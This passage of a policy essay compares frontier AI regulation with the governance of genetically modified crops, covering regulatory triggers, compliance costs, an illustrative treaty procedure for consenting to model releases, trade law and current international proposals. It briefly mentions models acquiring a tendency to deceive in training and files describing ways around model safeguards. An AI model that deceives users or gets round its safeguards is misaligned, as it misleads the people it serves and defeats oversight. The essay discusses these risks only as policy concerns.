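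A model's capability also depends on more than its training. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason at length before answering, and it beat many larger models at mathematics and coding. Such models do better when they have more computing power while answering, which a threshold on training compute doesn't count.

### Regulating the ability or the company

A capability trigger resembles Canada's rule on plants with novel traits, because both depend on the feature that could do harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that dangerous abilities often emerge during training, when they are hardest to identify, and that experts disagree about how to measure them. They add that a company has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if its legal duties begin when it finds one. Executive Order 14409 reduces that problem by leaving the decision to the NSA.

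OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and on other measurements. Developers would not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. This is close to a voluntary step-by-step principle, but unlike the crop version, it states what must be true before the next step. Kaplan welcomed the idea but listed drawbacks of using loss as a limit, including that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, where models learn much of their coding and science.

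Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer instead. Their sample law covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced AI. A company's spending changes more slowly than its models do, and officials without technical training can follow it. The rule would leave start-ups alone, and it could also address dangers that aren't tied to any one model, such as a spy on the staff or a stolen algorithm. Tadepalli's analysis somewhat supports looking at the whole company, since it suggests that progress depends heavily on the total computing power available for research.

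| Trigger | Nearest rule for organisms | Does the developer know in advance? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Breeding technique, as in EU law | Yes | Efficient models below the threshold |
| Measured capability | Novel traits, as in Canada | Not reliably | Abilities that nobody has measured |
| The developer's spending | None in the main crop laws | Yes | Small developers with dangerous models |

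The gap in the last row is serious. For example, a spending threshold would have missed ProdiGene, the small company whose vaccine maize was the most worrying of the American crop escapes. Its counterpart in AI might be a start-up that strips the safeguards from somebody else's open-weight model. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that more efficient training could bring in many smaller developers, which would be less able to comply with demanding rules.

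It seems better to combine triggers, as the EU's new gene-editing law does with technique and traits. An AI law could impose general duties on large companies and stricter ones for any model with a dangerous ability, whoever built it. How the tests combine also matters, because under California's law a developer that falls below either the computing threshold or the revenue threshold escapes most duties.

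### Would compliance costs concentrate AI development?

Fixed costs favoured large companies in crops, where AgbioInvestor's survey put regulation at 38% of the cost of a new trait. No comparable survey seems to exist for frontier models, but some arithmetic suggests that regulation's share of their cost is likely to be different.

Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce. If a developer spends $1 billion on everything else, compliance would have to cost about $600 million to reach the same 38% of the total. If the developer employs 100 people on testing and reports at $500,000 each, including their computing costs, compliance would cost $50 million, less than 5% of the total. At the frontier, the cost of training keeps out far more newcomers than the cost of compliance does.

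For a start-up that spends $10 million on everything else, the same $50 million would make up five sixths of its total costs. Market concentration therefore depends mainly on whom the rule exempts. Crop laws rarely made such exemptions, and a university breeding a new lettuce could need much the same regulatory dossier as Monsanto.

Delay could do more damage than the paperwork, as it did with crops. If a developer must wait three months to release a model that would lead the field for six, it loses half of that lead. An established company can sell its older models while it waits, but a newcomer has none.

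Regulators may also come to like having few firms to oversee. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval systems work best this way, because officials can watch every firm. A firm with more products on the way also has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. Convenience for officials would be a poor reason to design a rule that small developers cannot meet.

### Where the published comparisons conflict

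*Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance* opens by describing a technology that comes mostly from American companies and that most scientists consider safe, though a few commentators warn of planet-wide catastrophe. This description is fair for modified crops but fits frontier models less well, because their own developers have sometimes been unable to rule out serious harm. The costs of European caution are a reason not to regulate a safe product too strictly, but they are not evidence about whether a new model is safe.

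Critics of broad precaution also disagree about what to do instead. AEI argues that the EU's approach grew out of older AI systems built for analysing large datasets, and prefers rules for each application of a language model. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such rules can be more burdensome because they apply to everyone who uses the technology. They argue that one Texas bill might have required a small business to complete an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media. They add that users have little chance of detecting a flaw that a model acquired in training, such as a tendency to deceive.

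StarLink maize shows how a rule about use can fail. It was approved for animal feed but not for human food, and it entered the food supply anyway. A general-purpose model moves between uses even more easily than grain does. Rules for particular applications still make sense where the user controls the risk, as a hospital does when it decides whether to act on a model's diagnosis.

Vermeer suggests different precedents for different kinds of AI. AI that needs great resources and physical equipment might suit controls like those on nuclear technology, while AI that is dangerous but accessible might suit something like the governance of genetic engineering. But Vermeer counts genetic engineering among the technologies with physical assets that governments can control, and published weights are not such an asset. That puts open-weight models closer to encryption, the precedent Vermeer is most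 wary of. More efficient training could also make physical controls less effective. backslashN worries that international agreements based on monitoring large computing centres will fail if frontier models need less computing power than the agreements' designers assumed.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that approval rules copied from medicine would fit frontier AI badly for now, but they don't rule them out. American drug law began in 1906 with inspections and the power to remove products already on sale. Regulators began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s, and Congress required proof of effectiveness only in 1962. Lighter rules for AI could similarly produce the tests and expertise that stricter ones need. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge the risk of starting with lighter rules, since the worst harms might be hard to recover from. Learning from experience seems a reasonable bet for hosted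 models, but it is a much worse one for open weights, because a regulator that learns of a danger after release cannot apply the lesson to copies already in circulation.

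## Could governments require each other's consent to model releases?

A government that distrusts a foreign company's modified seed can refuse the shipment, but no treaty gives it an equivalent right over a foreign AI model. The procedure below adapts the Cartagena Protocol's advance informed agreement to illustrate what such a right could involve. It is not an existing proposal.

| Clause | Cartagena Protocol, for seed | Illustration, for models |
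|---|---|---|
| Who gives notice | The exporting country, or the exporter on its orders | The developer, on its home government's orders, through one shared clearing-house |
| What the file contains | The organism, its new trait, a risk assessment and earlier decisions | The model, the planned form of release, tests of dangerous abilities, known weaknesses and earlier decisions |
| Secrets | The company may mark them, but not the general description or the risk summary | A public summary, plus an annex that evaluators can read but not copy |
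| Time to decide | 270 days, with no limit on extensions | 30 days, with one extension of up to 15 |
| Silence | No consent | Consent for a hosted service, but not for open weights |
| First crossing | The first shipment | The first offer of access to customers in the country, or publication of the weights anywhere |

### Why these clauses differ

One notice is enough because a model, unlike a cargo of seed, often goes on sale in dozens of countries on the same day. The home government has to take part because it is best placed to punish a developer for a false statement. If the United States stayed out, as it has with the Protocol, other governments would have to rely on their own laws, as the EU already does with the AI Act. *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) argues that the Act's reach beyond Europe could deter American investment in AI. A developer that already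 writes model reports for the EU and public reports for California would have most of the file ready.

Confidential information about models needs more protection than confidential information about seed. A seed company mainly fears competitors, but a file that describes a working way around a model's safeguards could help an attacker. If 100 governments each held a copy, and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The clearing-house would therefore keep the sensitive annex on its own computers, and the weights would stay with the developer.

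The procedure also needs a rule on which reasons for refusal are valid. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two approaches in its discussion of the June export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A government can ask whether a model materially adds to what an adversary could already do with other tools, or it can treat a sensitive ability as reason enough on its own. The second approach is easier to administer, and it does not make officials wait for certainty while a capability spreads. But nearly every frontier model has some ability that an official could call sensitive, so a government that wanted to protect its own developers could refuse almost anything. The first approach seems better for a treaty, provided someone keeps an up-to-date comparison of what rival models can do, which few governments could manage alone.

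Developers also keep changing models after release. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity's Cartagena Protocol, a country that approves the import of an engineered seed must say how its decision applies to later imports of the same organism. A decision on a model could similarly cover every update that scores no higher than the original on agreed tests of dangerous abilities, and require a new notice for any update that scores higher.

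### When does a model cross a border?

A shipment of seed crosses a border once, at a known place, but it is less clear what is exported when a foreign user uses a hosted model. Hoefer asks whether the export is the weights, the act of producing an answer, or the capability itself.

A model's weights, its answers and its capability all have problems as triggers for consent. If only weights count, a hosted model doesn't need consent unless the developer installs it in a local data centre. If each answer counts, a tourist who uses the model on a laptop has imported it. If the capability counts, a scientific paper that explains how to build a similar model might need consent too.

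The illustration instead uses a commercial test, close to the EU's idea of placing a model on the market. A model crosses into a country when the developer first offers accounts or programming access to customers there. Some users would disguise their location, but the developer would comply if it took reasonable steps, such as checking billing addresses. Checking location is easier than checking nationality, which Anthropic could not do in June.

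Requiring consent is harder for model weights, because blocking downloads in one country achieves little when anyone elsewhere can pass on a copy. Weights first cross borders when they are published, so consent has to come before publication. But if every country had to agree, any one of them could stop publication for the whole world.

Gene drives pose the same problem, and the Protocol gives neighbouring countries only notice and consultation. The illustration goes a little further. A shared panel of evaluators would have to report before anyone published the weights. Governments would then have 30 days to object, and a majority of those voting could stop the release. Abstentions would not count, unlike in the EU's votes on crops. A release could still go ahead without the consent of countries that voted against it.

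### Fable 5 on two clocks

Suppose this procedure had existed in 2026, and Anthropic had filed a notice on 9 June, the day it launched Fable 5 at home.

| | 30-day clock | 270-day clock |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a decision | 9 July 2026 | 6 March 2027 |
| If silence means consent | Sales can begin on 9 July | Sales can begin on 6 March |
| If silence means refusal | No sales until the authority answers | No sales until the authority answers |

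Anthropic released Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5, in November 2026. Under the Protocol's time limit, an authority could have spent the last months of its assessment on a model that the company had already replaced, and the period for assessing Fable 5.2 would not end until the summer of 2027. If a new model arrived every five months, customers abroad would always be one or two generations behind. The 30-day limit would have taken up about a fifth of the time that Fable 5 was the company's latest general model.

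The shorter time limit would still have let a cautious government learn from the American launch, which would have served as a field trial. By 9 July, a foreign authority would have known about the weakness that Amazon reported, the American halt and Anthropic's new filter. Governments can learn this way only if some country releases the model first. The shorter limit also leaves little time for an authority's own experiments, so most of the evidence would have to exist before the period begins.

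Whether a government's silence counts as refusal or consent may matter more than how long it has to respond. Treating silence as refusal would protect an understaffed office, as it does for engineered seed, but a developer might answer regulators' questions in a large market and ignore them in a small one. If silence counted as consent, the same office would get only a warning before the release.

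For hosted services, treating silence as consent is the better default because a government can later order the developer to stop serving its users. Developers should not release open weights until the panel reports, however late that is. They would need some protection against a panel that never reports, such as a deadline after which it must publicly explain the delay.

### Countries with few evaluators

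Many of the Protocol's members are short of biosafety staff, and people who can test frontier models are probably scarcer. If 100 countries each assigned five evaluators to one model for 20 working days, they would use 10,000 person-days, mostly repeating the same tests. A shared team of 50 working for the same 20 days would use 1,000 person-days.

A clearing-house is the cheapest way to help small countries. It would publish other governments' decisions, the reasons for them, and reports of incidents after release. But experience with grain under the Protocol suggests that such a website protects only countries that have staff to read it and a law that lets them act on the information.

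Recognising another country's tests would help more, because it provides a judgement as well as information. A small country could announce in advance that if it does not respond to a request for consent, it adopts the decision of a named foreign institute. Its own staff could then concentrate on questions that foreign testers might neglect, such as whether a model's safeguards work in the local language, which a small team could test in a few days. Mexico made a similar argument about local conditions when it cited its high maize consumption.

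Britain has offered something similar. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says the government is opening the expertise of its AI Security Institute to other countries. But if every country relies on one institute, they will all miss what it misses, and its government may have reasons to favour its own companies. Two or three recognised institutes in different countries would be safer, though even they could not certify a model as safe. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's institute has said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems.

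### What trade law would allow

The SPS Agreement, under which Europe's national bans on modified crops were defeated, does not apply to models. A model is not a pest, a disease or a harmful substance in food, even if it could help someone create a disease. The agreement therefore would not require a government that refused a model to provide a risk assessment or to avoid undue delay, though other agreements might impose similar duties.

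The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) covers mandatory rules on the characteristics of goods and on related production methods. The trade scholar Marta Soprana argues that it covers the AI Act, because the Act sets compulsory requirements for an identifiable group of products. The fit is awkward because many AI rules concern how a developer tests and documents its work, and WTO members have long disagreed about whether the agreement covers production methods that leave no trace in the product. In *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제*, the South Korean trade official 고 (2026) adds that the agreement is designed for static, tangible goods, while AI changes over time and is both a good and a service. Members have never settled whether downloaded software is a good.

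If the agreement did apply, a consent rule could not restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security. That limit would make it hard to refuse a model that was no more dangerous than those already on sale. A government would also have to let other members comment on a draft rule, start from international standards where suitable ones exist, and complete its approvals as quickly as possible. It would have to accept other countries' test results whenever possible, if it trusted them, which would support recognition.

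Hosted models fit better under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), because customers buy answers and never receive the model. Its main duties on access and equal treatment apply only to services that a country has listed in its commitments. Many of those lists date from the 1990s and use headings such as data processing, so lawyers could argue over whether they cover frontier models. If a country has listed a service and requires authorisation to supply it, the country must answer a complete application within a reasonable time, so refusing an application by never replying would be difficult to defend.

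Both agreements also restrict discrimination. A government that required consent for foreign models but let its own companies release similar ones freely would risk a complaint. A country would therefore need an approval law for domestic models before it could safely require consent for imports.

A government could try to avoid all this by citing national security. WTO agreements let members take action they consider necessary to protect essential security interests, including in an "emergency in international relations". In 2019 a panel in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine held that it could check whether such an emergency existed. The United States rejects that kind of review, and its trade representative's office listed the exception's "broad authority" among its enforcement priorities for 2025. After taking this position and using export controls to cut foreigners off from Fable 5,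 the United States would look inconsistent if it denied an importing country the same freedom, though it could still retaliate.

Digital trade deals also limit when governments can demand source code. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, for example, forbids them to require source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of sale, though regulators may still require it for a specific investigation. Requiring every consent file to include the developer's code would probably break this rule, but requiring test results would not. It is unclear whether model weights count as source code, since they are learned in training rather than written by a programmer. The United States withdrew its support for source-code rules in the WTO's talks on electronic commerce, so there is no global version.

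Few trade agreements address AI directly. In *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, Azevedo (2024) counted five with provisions specifically on AI, and found that most such provisions encourage cooperation on trustworthy AI. They neither require consent to model releases nor prohibit such a requirement.

### Complaints and threats

No government is publicly known to have brought a formal WTO dispute over a rule on model releases. China came closest when it questioned the EU's draft AI Act in the WTO's Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade from March 2022 into 2023. It called the Act's definition of AI too broad and objected to officials' access to source code. The EU replied that officials would need to make a reasoned request for the code. Such complaints lead to discussion and carry no penalty.

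American pressure has been stronger, though it has mostly concerned other digital laws. In March 2026 the US Trade Representative published its annual list of foreign trade barriers (USTR, 2026). *Trump's Updated "Special Book"*, an account by the consumer group Public Citizen, reports that the list includes the AI Act and five other jurisdictions' AI policies (St. Louis, 2026). Most of those five entries concern support for local AI industries, such as Japan's subsidies. The list also includes restrictions on genetically engineered food in 16 jurisdictions, among them the EU and Mexico. ICLE, an American law and economics centre, also named the AI Act as a trade barrier in a submission to the trade representative. It estimated that each EU measure listed in its submission costs, or is likely to cost, major American technology companies more than $100 million a year.

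The clearest threat came on 24 July 2026, the day after the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Trump promised an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States impose tariffs in response to foreign practices that burden its commerce (冯, 2026, *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*). *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (CBS News, 2026) also describes the threat as a response to fines on technology companies. US lawmakers had already urged a Section 301 investigation into the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*).

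This shows what a country that refused an American model might face, although none of it was about model safety. The United States can impose Section 301 tariffs on exporters outside the technology sector, without waiting for a WTO panel. Promises made in bilateral talks could also constrain governments. South Korea has pledged not to discriminate against American companies in its digital laws, according to Asia Business Daily's *USTR* (2026). Many frontier developers are American, so even a neutral consent rule would heavily affect American companies, and the US government might call that discrimination.

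China has complained about rules that single out its suppliers. TWN, a network that follows trade talks for developing countries, reports that China urged the EU to delete or rewrite cybersecurity provisions on "high-risk suppliers". A government that refused models because of where the developer was based, without testing them, could expect the same objection.

### The Manchester Compact and other proposals

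The most prominent current plan comes from Britain, which will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The Prime Minister's Office promised that the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

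The published outline gives no country the right to refuse a model. Its second and third guardrails could still produce much of what a consent procedure needs, including a common file, incident reports and tests that several governments trust.

Britain plans to seek this agreement before it introduces its own AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The Protocol's history is a reason to doubt that order, because the treaty mattered most where countries had a national law to apply. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles.

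Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a system much closer to binding control. National regulators would eventually decide, after independent tests, whether to authorise the release of high-risk models. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, would check that each country's regulatory system worked. Countries without a certified system could not import the most advanced AI chips.

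This would give governments a strong reason to join, which the Protocol never did. That incentive depends on frontier models continuing to need huge numbers of chips. Belfield concedes that big improvements in algorithms would weaken the case, and algorithms have since improved a lot. Belfield also expected the institutions to take years or decades to build.

### Would consent protect the country that refuses?

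The best argument for binding consent is that the people who bear the risk of a release often have no say in it. The developer earns the revenue and its home government gains the strategic advantage, but someone could use the model to attack a hospital anywhere. A duty to notify would give other governments time to prepare, while a right to refuse would also let them bargain for better safeguards, at least if their markets were large enough for the developer to care.

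Refusing a model does not keep its dangers out of a country. A country that refuses modified seed will usually have fewer modified plants, but one that refuses a hosted model can still suffer a cyberattack by someone using it from abroad, while its own defenders have to manage without the model. Borders would not stop a pathogen designed with a model's help either. National consent protects best against harm to the model's users, such as manipulation or bad medical advice, but governments chose to regulate frontier models mostly because of other dangers.

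For the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons, the decision that matters is made in the developer's own country before release. Other governments would gain more from a say in that decision, through common tests and agreed conditions for release, than from separate powers over imports. A shared process would also avoid making everyone wait for the slowest importing country.

But it asks more of the exporting countries. Chatham House (2026) judges that the present political economy of AI makes coordination "close to impossible", because the United States and China put national advantage before cooperation, while middle powers struggle to keep up. It advises governments to prepare now for what they could agree after an AI-driven crisis. Useful preparation would include a tested notification form and a few trusted evaluators, which governments could set up without American or Chinese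 consent, although binding control over releases would need both countries' consent. Access to chips could persuade countries that import them to join, but it gives the United States, which already controls much of the supply, little reason to let other governments delay its own companies' models.
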